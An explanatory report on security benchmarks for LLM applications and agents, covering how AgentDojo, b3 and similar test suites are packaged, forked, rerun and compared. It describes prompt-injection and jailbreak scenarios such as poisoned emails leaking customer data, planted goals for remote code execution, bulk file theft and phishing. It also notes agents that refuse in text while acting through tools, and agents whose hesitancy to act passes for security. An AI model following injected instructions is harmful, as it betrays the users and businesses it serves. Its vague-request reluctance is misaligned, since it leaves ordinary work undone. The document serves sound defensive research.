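# Shared, Forkable Security Benchmarks for LLM Applications: How They Are Extended, Maintained and Trusted

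## What is a shared security benchmark for LLM applications?

An LLM application is a product built around a large language model (LLM), such as a support chatbot, a program that answers questions from a company's files, or an assistant that sorts mail. The product also includes its developers' prompts, the data sources it reads, the tools it can use and any filters around them. A security benchmark for LLM applications is a set of attack scenarios used to measure how often the attacks succeed. Each scenario specifies the application's role and task, where the attacker can insert text, and a success check, which is the code or judging model that determines whether the attacker reached the goal. The benchmark is shared when its authors publish the scenarios on terms that let other people run and repair them and add new ones.

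### An assistant that reads customer emails

An online shop might use an LLM to handle its support inbox. The developers write a standing instruction, the system prompt, which tells the model to answer questions about orders and keep customers' details private. They also connect tools, which are functions that the model can call and the surrounding software runs, for looking up orders, sending emails and issuing refunds. A support worker then asks the assistant to deal with the morning's messages, one of which is a complaint about a missing parcel. The model calls the order lookup, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then calls the tool for sending a reply or issuing a refund. This loop makes the assistant an agent. The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly defines an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, acts on each output and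 feeds the results into the next prompt.

The support worker or an outsider might attack the assistant. The support worker could use role-play, for instance, to get the model to break its rules and reveal a customer's home address. User input that gets a model to break its rules is called a jailbreak. An outsider with no access to the assistant can still send the shop an email containing instructions addressed to the model. If the model follows them as though the support worker had typed them, the outsider has carried out a prompt injection. NIST gives a nearly identical example, in which a model inside an email client forwards private messages to an attacker's inbox. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, because "prompt injection" alone sometimes also covers a user's attempts to override the system prompt.

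In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection is hard to eliminate. In SQL injection, an older attack, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can't run data as a command. An LLM has no such separation. It receives the system prompt, the worker's request and the stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Training and markers can make it less likely to follow instructions in the email, but David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fully prevented.

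### Why testing the model does not test the application

The simplest security test sends prompts to a bare model and reads the replies. For the shop, that leaves out most of what determines the damage. David C recommends that a model processing someone's text have only that person's privileges. An assistant built that way would have no refund tool while it read a stranger's email. Even if an injection fooled the model completely, no money would move, so a test of the application would record a successful defence even though a test of the model would record a failure. Reading only the replies can also make a failure look like a refusal. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a model refused a harmful request in its text but carried it out through its tool calls.

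Wei and colleagues measured how much the success of attacks depends on the harness, the software around a model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and records the results. They ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three harnesses, where attacks succeeded in 40.0%, 45.8% and 48.6% of cases. The benchmark has only 120 cases, so chance could account for much of that spread. The success rate for attacks that arrived by email varied more, from 45.0% to 62.5%, but was based on even fewer cases.

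*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, found a larger effect. It took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in a simple harness and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Some of the drop is probably due to selection, since an attack chosen because it worked once may fail on a second try even in the same harness, but selection seems unlikely to explain a loss of more than three quarters.

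*Safety Under Scaffolding* provides contrary evidence. Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and through three kinds of surrounding software, two of which had an average effect of less than one percentage point. Those tests covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal, with no attacker trying to reach a tool, so they are only loosely relevant to the shop's problem. The averages also hid large differences between models, so a tester has to test the particular product they want to know about. With the third kind of software, which splits a question among several model calls, one model did 16.8 points worse on the sycophancy test and another did 18.8 points better.

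### Why one score is not enough

The usual measure of security is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reached the goal, according to the success check. If the shop feeds its assistant 200 poisoned emails and 30 of them make it email a customer's data to a stranger, the ASR is 15%. An assistant that refuses every request would have an ASR of zero but complete no tasks, so a benchmark also needs to measure benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the application completes when nobody attacks it.

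In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) tested an agent on 30 malicious scenarios, each with 12 attack variants, and 20 harmless tasks. With no defence, the ASR was 33.3%. A stern system prompt plus a keyword filter reduced it to zero. So did a second pair of defences, which required a recorded confirmation before any risky action and checked each tool call against a fixed list of permitted values. The agent completed none of the harmless tasks with the first pair and all 20 with the second, a difference that ASR alone does not show. These results come from one author's testbed with home-made defences. On a set of banking tasks from an established benchmark, the second pair let through 0.5% of attacks and reduced utility by 6.9 points.

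Most real choices are less lopsided. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared defences around GPT-4o mini, an old and small OpenAI model. With CaMeL, 5% of attacks succeeded, and the assistant finished 32.5% of its users' tasks while under attack. With PromptArmor, 12.5% of attacks succeeded, and the assistant finished 75% of the tasks. Which is better for the shop depends on how much harm a leaked message would do it compared with an unanswered customer, which the benchmark can't measure.

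A utility score can also reveal that a low ASR is not due to defence. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR, at 3.2%. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the runs hit a spending cap and stopped early, often before an attack could finish. The model's low utility score was a hint of this, as it completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

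A benchmark's ordinary tasks have to be realistic for it to work. When a customer emails a shop "please send it to my new address", the shop wants its assistant to follow that instruction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers and found that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's own request specifies in full. A defence can discard everything in an email that looks like an instruction and still complete such tasks. When the team tested eight defences on tasks that depend on what the agent reads while working, none combined strong security with high utility and low delay.

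### From lists of prompts to working environments

The first widely used benchmarks were lists of harmful requests, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, which testers sent to a chat model to see whether it would comply. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and in 2023 researchers described the indirect form, in which the attacker puts instructions in a web page or document instead of sending them to the model. InjecAgent (2024) had 1,054 single-step cases with instructions planted in the output of simulated tools. AgentDojo, from the same year, gave agents simulated email, banking and calendar tools whose contents change as the agent works. By 2026 Nguyen and colleagues were giving agents a real command line inside a sealed-off computer. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) count two agent safety benchmarks in 2023 and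 40 by early 2026.

Lists of threats have moved in the same direction. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranking of the main risks to LLM applications. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that the August 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second. Excessive agency, which means giving an application more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs, rose from sixth to third. OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents in December 2025, which starts with hijacking of an agent's goal and misuse of its tools, in that order, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The shop's assistant is exposed to all of these risks.

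Prompt injection ranks first because of practitioners' judgement. OWASP (2026) checked the community's ranking against thousands of real incidents, and Coker notes that prompt injection would not have made the top ten by incident count alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but there would also be few recorded cases if attackers had not tried it much yet, and incident counts can't distinguish the two explanations. Controlled tests can at least show whether an attack would work if someone tried it.

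### The case for a common library

The 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued were developed separately, with different assumptions about the attacker and measures that can't be converted into one another. The team ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.10, which gives no sign that the rankings agree. Some disagreement is natural because the four benchmarks cover different risks, and a model can resist injected instructions while still obeying a malicious user. Still, a company that consulted only one benchmark could reach a very different conclusion about which model to buy depending on which one it chose.

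The hope is that people who have never met can build a common library of scenarios. A bank's security team might write an attack that arrives by email, a hospital's team might write one that arrives in a scanned letter, and the shop could run both without having to invent either. Combining benchmarks can also create new pairings if their tasks and attacks share a format. *INFUSE* has 40 tasks and 56 attacks, so it allows up to 2,240 pairings (fewer in practice, because each attack needs a task with somewhere suitable to plant it). Two separate benchmarks of that size would allow at most 4,480 pairings in total, but pooling them would raise the maximum to 80 times 112, or 8,960. Pooling also means that more people examine each scenario, and a faulty success check has to be found only once.

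Benchmark authors have borrowed ways of sharing work from open-source programmers. A fork is a separately maintained copy of a project, which its new owners can change without the original authors' consent. The original is called the upstream project, and its maintainers can merge changes from a fork into their own version. A register is a public index that links to benchmarks stored in their authors' own repositories. If the shop's security team copies a benchmark and writes 50 refund scenarios for it, the team has made a fork. It can keep the fork private, publish it, offer the new scenarios to the upstream maintainers, or list the fork in a register.

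Forking and extending ordinary software is mostly harmless. If someone forks a mail program and adds a calendar, users can try it and see whether it works, and the original still sends mail as before. But a benchmark produces a score, and what that score means depends on the scenarios tested. Suppose attacks on the shop's assistant succeed in 10 of the original 100 scenarios, an ASR of 10%, and in 20 of the 50 new ones. The ASR under the same benchmark name is now 30 out of 150, or 20%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

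Real changes can move scores further than that. *The Devil is in the Context* tested two models without added defences on 40 existing cases and then on 40 new variants. The attack success rate rose from 5% to 25% for one model and from 0% to 45% for the other. Some variants changed the user's task, the attacker's goal and the success criteria all at once, so the increase can't be attributed to any one change. Scores can also shift when the questions themselves stay the same. When Gringras removed the multiple-choice options from otherwise identical questions, which also meant scoring the answers differently, results on the sycophancy test rose by 19.6 points.

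No common library has become the accepted standard. Partial ones include Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmarks that run on one harness, and AgentDojo with its forks. They fall short of the library people hope for because they are hard to maintain and version, their scores are hard to compare, and vendors can game them.

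## What does a scenario need so that strangers can rerun it?

Suppose the shop's security team discovers that a poisoned message can make its assistant leak a customer's phone number, and publishes the case for others to run. A stranger can expect the same result only if the published scenario includes everything that could affect it. The attack text is an obvious part, but the version number of a software library is easy to overlook because the original author's computer already has the right one.

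Official guidance covers only some of what strangers need to rerun a scenario. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The document defines an evaluation protocol as the full set of procedures a tester follows, including how to format prompts, query models and score outputs. It recommends identical scoring whenever testers compare models, but lets prompts differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. It does not cover attack testing or agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, described consistent practices for reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

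### The parts of a scenario

In one possible scenario for the shop, the assistant reads support tickets, looks up customers and sends email. The attacker poses as a customer asking about a late parcel and can write anything in the body of one ticket, but has no other access. The attacker wants the assistant to email another customer's phone number to an outside address.

| Part | In the shop's scenario | What goes wrong without it |
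|---|---|---|
| Role and task | The full system prompt and the worker's request to answer ticket 17 | Testers run a more cautious or more eager assistant |
| Tools and starting data | Tools for reading tickets, looking up customers and sending email; 20 tickets, 50 invented customers, an empty outbox | The attack may find nothing to steal, or no way to send it |
| Attacker's writable field | The body of ticket 17, up to 2,000 characters | Testers give the attacker different powers |
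| Success check | The outbox contains an email to the outside address with customer 8's phone number in it | Testers count different things as success |
| Utility check | The outbox contains a reply to ticket 17 with the correct delivery date | An assistant that does nothing looks secure |
| Model and settings | The model's dated version, its randomness setting, a limit of 15 tool calls | Testers compare different systems under one name |
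| Attempt budget | One fixed attack text, no revisions | A persistent attacker makes a model look weaker |
| Pinned software | Exact versions of the harness and every library | The code breaks, or runs differently |
| Licence | Permission to copy, change and republish | Nobody else can safely publish a repaired version |

The wording of the agent's role in the system prompt can decide the result. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested a defence on AgentDojo, the benchmark with simulated email and banking tools. With the default system prompt, no attack succeeded in the reported trials. In the run records, however, the agent often put off financial actions when the request was vague, so part of its apparent security was reluctance to act. A system prompt that encouraged the agent to act on its own reduced this reluctance. A stranger working from only a summary of the prompt could easily have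 written either version.

A scenario needs to specify which field the attacker can write to, because a model may resist text in one place and obey it in another. "The attacker controls a web page" is too loose a description to rerun. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, measured how often agents engaged with malicious content planted in web pages, such as pop-ups. Across four types of planted content, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with each in at most 5.4% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3%. But direct prompt injection, which used a different channel, achieved the attacker's goal in about a third of cases against both models.

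The success check has to be exact as well. Suppose the shop's assistant puts customer 8's phone number in its reply to ticket 17 instead of sending it to the outside address. The number has leaked, but the check in the table records a failed attack. AgentDojo's checks are similarly strict. If the agent tries to send the attacker money but transfers it to the wrong account, the attack counts as failed. There are good reasons for a strict check, but a stranger who writes a looser one from memory will get a higher ASR from identical runs.

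The number of attempts an attacker gets can change a result more than any of this. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against each of seven agents, while an attacker with up to 64 attempts per task succeeded on between 31% and 95%.

The licence affects whether strangers can safely publish a corrected version of a scenario, though it doesn't affect scores. Copyright law by default reserves copying and adaptation for the author, so publishing a correction risks infringement if the repository has no licence, even if anyone can read it.

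### One model call or a whole environment

Benchmark authors package these parts in two main ways. One is to freeze an agent at one moment and test what the model does next. Inspect Evals' *b3* (Backbone Breaker Benchmark) uses this format, and its developers call each frozen moment a threat snapshot. A snapshot contains the system prompt, the available tools, everything the model has read so far, the place where the attack goes and a method for scoring the output. The tester inserts an attack, calls the model once and scores the response.

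*b3* has ten invented applications. In one, a travel planner has just read several web pages, and the attacker tries to use one of them to get a phishing link into the itinerary. In another, a poisoned document tries to make a legal assistant leak confidential data. Each application comes in three versions: one with a basic system prompt, one with a stricter prompt and, where relevant, more harmless data around the attack, and one with the basic prompt plus a judge that can veto the response. The model under test also serves as the judge.

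To collect attacks, the developers turned the applications into a game, Gandalf: Agent Breaker, and recruited 947 players. The game randomly assigned each player one of seven models to attack and scored every attempt from 0 to 100. Players wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) scored above 75, the threshold for success. The developers replayed the successful attacks against all seven models and kept the seven attacks with the highest average score for each version of each application, leaving 210 attacks, about 0.1% of the total.

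They then tested 31 models, running each attack five times against each of the three versions of its target application, for a total of 3,150 attacked runs per model. The vulnerability score is the average result. It differs from an attack success rate because several of the checks give partial credit. An attack that extracts half of a secret system prompt can score above zero, so a vulnerability score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of attacks succeeded.

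Most models were more secure when they reasoned before answering, but two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, became less secure. Larger models without reasoning were no more secure than smaller ones from the same family. Models available only through a company's service generally did better than those with downloadable weights, but the services may include extra filters, so the difference may not come from the models alone.

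Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Claude Opus 4.1, all with reasoning on, had the lowest vulnerability scores. They may have had an advantage because the developers used seven other models to select the attacks. The ranking changed little when the developers selected attacks in other ways. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is no guide to what a company should buy now.

*b3* is easier to rerun than most benchmarks because Inspect Evals supplies the code, a change log and a script for repeating the original experiments. However, one of the checks uses an OpenAI service to compare the meaning of texts. Lakera, the security company behind the benchmark, warns that testers therefore need an OpenAI account whichever model they test, and the check would stop working if OpenAI withdrew the service. Lakera also estimates that repeating the full set of models costs thousands of dollars.

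The missing attacks are a bigger problem. The developers left the strongest ones out of the public data for safety and to make it harder for companies to tune their models to the benchmark. Across the models, the public attacks had a mean score of 0.18, compared with 0.56 for the 210 attacks in the benchmark. A stranger with only the public attacks should therefore expect much lower vulnerability scores than the published ones, even with identical code.

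The alternative to a snapshot is a full environment such as AgentDojo's, which changes as the agent works. In the attack on the shop, the assistant has to open ticket 17, look up customer 8 and send the phone number out. A snapshot could begin just after the assistant opened the ticket and test whether its next step was to look up customer 8. In an environment, the assistant would have to reach the ticket on its own, and the attack would count as successful only if the email was in the outbox at the end.

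A snapshot takes few resources to run, and every model gets exactly the same input, so a tester can see which step failed. But it can't show how often an agent would reach that step. *b3* acknowledges, for example, that a snapshot can't measure how likely an application is to retrieve a poisoned document. *b3* also didn't measure utility.

For attacks with several steps, they suggest chaining snapshots and taking the lowest vulnerability score in the chain as a lower bound on the overall risk, since an attacker might also succeed by other routes. That bound seems too high for the chain itself. If looking up customer 8 and sending the email each succeed half the time, independently, both happen in only a quarter of runs, but the lowest score in the chain is 0.5.

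Results from full environments suggest that the later steps matter a lot. In *ANGLER*, agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, but the attacker's goal was achieved in only 17.1%. A test that stopped at the click would have counted about three times as many successful attacks. The lower figure isn't entirely reassuring, because an agent that clicks may land on a page with further attacks, and some agents may fail to finish the attacker's task only because they aren't capable enough. Some benchmarks therefore report both stages. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), WASP, another benchmark for web agents, distinguishes partial progress from completion of the attacker's goal.

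Testing whether an attack changes anything in the application can also distinguish models that otherwise look similar. *BrowseSafe++* compared attacks that only had to alter the agent's answer with attacks that had to change the application's state. Against GPT-5.5, the answer attacks succeeded on 81.4% of tasks and the state attacks on 28.5%. Against the open-weight model Kimi K2, the figures were 97.0% and 91.4%. The gap between the models was about 16 points for answer attacks and 63 points for state attacks.

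An environment gives strangers more to install, and more can break. For a quick comparison of models, snapshots are probably the better choice. The shop needs the environment because it wants to know whether customer data would leave its systems.

### How many published benchmarks run?

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing benchmarks were packaged. They looked for every benchmark on jailbreaks, prompt injection or hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up) released between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and 1 November 2024, and found 31. Two doctoral researchers independently followed each benchmark's instructions to run its example scripts, and gave up if setup and debugging took more than four hours. When their results differed, the team counted the better one. The manual testing took more than 220 hours.

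Only 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran without changes. Nine ran after repairs, three never ran, and seven had no code to run, including four with no public repository. The most common faults were mismatched library versions and file paths that existed only on the author's computer. Just 16% had a flawless installation guide. Thirteen of the benchmarks concern hallucination, which isn't a security problem. Without them, the share that ran without changes is still 39% (seven of 18).

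Repairing a benchmark so that it runs can also change what it tests. In late 2023 OpenAI changed how programs call its models through its Python library, which caused problems in six of the 27 public repositories. One tester followed OpenAI's instructions and rewrote the calls. The other wrote code that translated old calls into new ones, or altered the library itself. Both approaches worked, and a paper using either could have claimed to use the original benchmark. Chu and colleagues worry that such repairs lead to different scores, which is plausible, but they don't report scores from the two versions for comparison. Pinning the library's version would have prevented the problem in four of the six repositories. The other two mixed old and new calls, so no single version could have run all their code.

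The team also examined what predicted adoption, measured mainly by citations per day. The strongest predictor was the h-index of a benchmark's best-known author, a measure of how often other researchers cite that person's work (a correlation of 0.71). Benchmarks with runnable code had significantly more citations than those without accessible code, but the team couldn't establish a difference in citations between benchmarks with runnable code and those with broken code. The study is therefore weak evidence that researchers reward authors for making their code work. Automated measures of code quality, such as adherence to standard style, didn't predict citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, since many people cite benchmarks they never run.

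Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement in runnability over the two years. Their sample ends before most of today's agent benchmarks appeared, so the 39% figure may not apply to current benchmarks. Shared collections with common harnesses could have raised the rate since then, but agent benchmarks have more parts that can fail than the lists of prompts that dominated the earlier period.

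### Rebuilding attacks from papers

If authors don't supply working code, someone else has to reconstruct the attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, automates this for jailbreaks. One AI model reads a paper and any code its authors released, then writes a detailed specification. A second model turns the specification into a code module that plugs into a shared harness. A third checks the module line by line and sends it back for correction until it passes or reaches the maximum number of rounds. The system then runs the attack under conditions as close as possible to the original paper's and compares the ASR with the published one.

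The team rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 with the help of official code and eight from the paper alone, in an average of 28 minutes each. The new rates typically differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points, ranging from 16 points below to 20 above, and six of the 30 attacks missed by more than ten points. Because overshoots and undershoots cancel out, the new rates were on average only 0.26 points higher than the published ones.

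The repair procedure also included an extra round for attacks that fell more than ten points short of their published rates, but not for those that overshot by more than ten points. Six attacks went through this round, and without it the average would probably have been one or two points below the published rates.

Even so, a difference of 5.7 points may be about as small as anyone could expect. If an attack's true ASR is 80%, and the original test and the reproduction each use 50 requests, chance alone would put their results about six points apart on average. With several hundred requests each, chance would explain much less of the difference.

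A larger mismatch can have several causes. An attack called SATA-MLM rose from 68% to 88%, partly because the new version retried more effectively when the model gave an unusable answer. A model tested against this stronger version would look less secure. Another attack, ISA, fell from 72% to 56%, although its main steps matched the original code. Fang and colleagues suspect details such as message formatting and the default limit on output length. For three attacks, the team used GPT-4o to judge success where the original researchers had used people. A provider might also have changed the model since the paper came out. Readers can't tell from the size of the gap which of these happened, or whether the published figure was wrong.

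In an experiment on five attacks, the system's versions had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 66.5% when it had only the papers and 86.3% when it also had the authors' code. The difference arose mostly because the code settled details the papers left out, such as default settings and retries. For GTA, a complicated attack, the difference was 48.6 points. But the published average was 77.0%, so the versions built with code were 9.3 points too high, while those built without it were 10.5 points too low. The team had deliberately included attacks with some of the largest overshoots, which may explain why the average with code was too high. The experiment is good evidence that having the code changes the result, but weaker evidence that it brings the result closer to the published one.

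Matching the published rate doesn't prove that two attacks are the same either, so Fang and colleagues inspected some of the modules directly. For an attack that rewrites requests in the past tense, the original and rebuilt versions had the same outcomes on three test cases, but on one case, one version needed two more rewrites than the other. With a lower limit on attempts, that case could have counted as a failure. The team also compared four modules with their sources on eight criteria, including control flow and retry limits. All four passed, scoring 12 to 16 out of 16.

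## What happens when a security benchmark is forked?

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released AgentDojo in 2024. Since then, a US government institute has forked it, Inspect Evals has adopted much of that fork, and other researchers have published corrected copies and closely related benchmarks. People now use the name AgentDojo for at least four different sets of test cases. One model's attack success rate is 16 percentage points lower on Inspect Evals' version than on the original.

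### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated workplaces: an office account with email, a calendar and cloud storage (Workspace), a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own tools and invented data. The agent gets a user task, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and the attacker has a goal, such as making the agent forward a security code to an outsider. The benchmark pairs every user task in a workplace with every attacker goal there, so Workspace's 40 user tasks and six goals made 240 cases. The four workplaces together had 97 user tasks, 27 goals and 629 cases.

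AgentDojo's data contains placeholders in places where an attacker could write, such as the body of an email. Every user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which AgentDojo uses to work out which placeholders the agent will read. It puts the attack in those placeholders, so an agent that follows the correct sequence will read it.

When the agent finishes, one piece of code checks whether it completed the user's task and another checks whether it met the attacker's goal, mainly by comparing the workplace's data before and after. The team avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The checks give no credit for partly meeting a goal, so the attack success rate was 0% for a travel goal that required GPT-4o to both book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker, although it often did one of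 the two.

Debenedetti and colleagues expected attacks to change, so they made the parts replaceable. To add a task or goal, a contributor writes an instruction, a check and the correct tool calls. An attack is a function that takes any goal and returns the text to plant, and a defence is a component that can be added to the agent. Because attacks and goals are separate, a new attack can be used with every existing goal. One new Workspace goal creates 40 new cases, one for each user task, so a small contribution can change the benchmark a lot.

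### The US institute's fork

The US AI Safety Institute is part of NIST and now has the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff spent several days improving AgentDojo and published the result as AgentDojo-Inspect. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), the fork's entry in a government data catalogue, lists four changes:

- The staff connected AgentDojo to Inspect, the harness that Inspect Evals uses.
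- They repaired faulty tasks and deleted some that they considered to be of low quality.
- They added Workspace goals that involve stealing data in bulk.
- They built an environment where the agent has a command line, along with tasks that test whether an attacker can run programs on it.

AgentDojo's maintainers merged most of the repairs and the new Workspace goals. The entry does not mention whether they also merged the connection to Inspect, the deletions or the command-line environment.

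CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes new attack goals for three risks. For remote code execution, the staff gave the agent a Linux command line in an isolated container representing the user's computer. The attacker aimed to make the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address, which would let the attacker run any code on that computer. For database exfiltration, the goals included making the agent send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger. For automated phishing, the goal was to make the agent email everyone the user was due to meet, addressing each person individually and including a link to supposed meeting notes. The staff frequently got the agent to follow the malicious instructions in all three areas.

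They tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. The staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks aimed at this model, using a random sample of Workspace user tasks. On other Workspace tasks, the best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces. Testing on separate tasks makes it unlikely that the attacks succeeded only because of quirks in the tasks used to write them.

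The team also tested how repeated attempts affect success, using five goals that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The average ASR rose from 57% with one attempt per case to 80% with 25. If every case had carried the same 57% chance on each attempt, the attack would have succeeded in practically all of them within 25 attempts. It failed in about a fifth, so some cases must have been far harder for the attacker than others. CAISI also warns that an average can hide differences in harm. Running a malicious script was both highly damaging and often successful, while sending a harmless email matters little however often it works.

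The rise from 11% to 81% came from new attack texts that are not included in the downloadable fork. The two institutes have not made these attacks public, according to *AgentDojo*, Inspect Evals' documentation for its version of the benchmark. *b3* also has both public and private attacks.

### How the fork entered Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals adopted the institute's extensions, including the command-line tasks, in a workplace named Workspace Plus. Workspace Plus has all 40 user tasks and 14 attacker goals from Workspace, plus two user tasks and one attacker goal that need the command line. By default, testers get Workspace Plus instead of Workspace.

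Inspect Evals left out AgentDojo's example defences and uses Inspect's own software to run the agent and its tools. It includes only version 1.2.1 of the tasks, so testers can't use it to rerun the original 2024 tasks.

Inspect Evals tested two models on its version of AgentDojo, leaving out the command-line tasks and using AgentDojo's standard attack, and published the results beside those from AgentDojo's leaderboard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an attack success rate of 7.3% on the leaderboard and 8.5% on Inspect Evals, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4o's rate was 47.7% on the leaderboard and 31.4% on Inspect Evals, although it completed almost the same share of ordinary tasks in both. The gap between the two models shrank from 40 points to 23.

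The extra cases in Inspect Evals could account for the whole drop in GPT-4o's attack success rate if almost none of the attacks in them worked. The leaderboard percentages are consistent with a set of 629 cases, in which 300 attacks on GPT-4o succeeded. Inspect Evals has 944 cases without the command-line tasks, and 31.4% of those is about 296. Attacks in the extra cases may rarely work because stealing data in bulk can take many steps. But the repaired checks and the different agent software could also have changed the results, and separating these causes would require running the old cases on the new software.

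### Why papers report 629 cases or 949

*SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, gives a breakdown that explains the larger total. It used AgentDojo v1.2.1, which has 560 cases in Workspace and the original numbers everywhere else. Workspace still has 40 user tasks, so its goals must have increased from six to 14. Eight extra goals times 40 tasks makes 320 cases, the difference between 629 and 949. This fits the US institute's statement that AgentDojo had merged its Workspace goals.

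| Version | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Banking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2024 | 40 × 6 = 240 | 21 × 5 = 105 | 20 × 7 = 140 | 16 × 9 = 144 | 629 |
| AgentDojo v1.2.1 | 40 × 14 = 560 | 105 | 140 | 144 | 949 |
| Inspect Evals, no command line | 560 | 20 × 5 = 100 | 140 | 144 | 944 |
| Inspect Evals, default | 42 × 15 = 630 | 100 | 140 | 144 | 1,014 |

Inspect Evals has one fewer Slack task than AgentDojo, perhaps because the US institute deleted it and AgentDojo kept it. Workspace's growth from 38% of the original cases to 59% of those in v1.2.1 matters more, because an agent that is unusually good or bad at resisting attacks through email now gets a noticeably different overall score.

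Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo*, a copy of AgentDojo's release notes on a site that indexes open-source projects, has no entry for the eight new goals. The notes mostly use software release numbers, which had reached 0.1.34, while the tasks have a separate benchmark version, such as v1.2.1. A repair to the travel tasks in release 0.1.9 created a new benchmark version, and release 0.1.30 fixed problems in "Benchmark v1.2".

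Other entries describe repairs that could change scores without adding cases. Release 0.1.15 corrected a Workspace check that sometimes recorded an attack as failed when the agent had done what the attacker wanted. That fault could only make agents look safer than they were. Release 0.1.25 repaired a calendar tool that miscalculated the end time of some meetings, which could have affected whether agents completed ordinary tasks. Two papers that both report 629 cases may therefore have used different checks or tools.

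Papers also keep citing the old total. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), published months after the fork, describes AgentDojo as having 629 cases, though its own work uses the banking tasks, whose number hadn't changed. A version number also isn't enough to identify which cases a paper used. *SecPO* (2026) used v1.2.1, but its test of many candidate injections ran only 80 pairs of tasks and goals. The Workspace pairs covered goals 0 to 5, which are probably the original six.

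Results from different versions can end up in the same table. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentDojo as having 949 cases and compares a new defence with older ones. For three of the older defences, the ASRs in its table (7.95%, 27.82% and 6.84%) match those in the 2024 paper to the second decimal place, so they almost certainly come from the 629-case version. The ASR without any defence, 57.69%, also matches a table in the 2024 paper, but another table there gives 47.69% for the same model and the standard attack, so the higher figure may be a misprint. The new defence let no attacks through, so it is probably still more secure than the older ones despite these problems. The size of the improvement is less certain, as is the comparison of how many ordinary tasks each defence allows.

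### Adding attacks without forking

Researchers can also turn an ordinary benchmark into a security benchmark without copying it. τ-bench tests whether customer-service agents can handle airline bookings and shop orders, but it includes no attacker. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) adds one by putting a layer of software, called a gateway, around the original environment. When the agent looks up a product, the gateway gets the answer from τ-bench, inserts the attack text and passes the result to the agent. The tester chooses which part the attacker controls, which attack to use and what counts as success.

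When a malicious customer sought unauthorised compensation or upgrades from the airline, attacks succeeded on 29.3% of tasks against GPT-4o and 2.7% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a malicious product catalogue was used to try to extract a shopper's name and postcode, the rates were 34.8% for GPT-4o and 39.1% for Claude. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the rise in Claude's rate to the change of attacker. However, their full results show that the customer attacks used airline tasks and the catalogue attacks used retail tasks, with agents built in different ways, so those differences could explain part of the rise.

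A gateway leaves the original tasks intact, so a tester can see how an attack affects an agent's normal work. Claude completed 67.2% of the retail tasks without an attack and 48.4% with the malicious catalogue. The gateway's developers also don't need τ-bench's maintainers to accept any changes. But they have to update the gateway if τ-bench changes how agents connect, and decide whether the attacker is realistic. A malicious catalogue is less of a threat to a shop that writes its own product descriptions than to one that lists goods from outside sellers.

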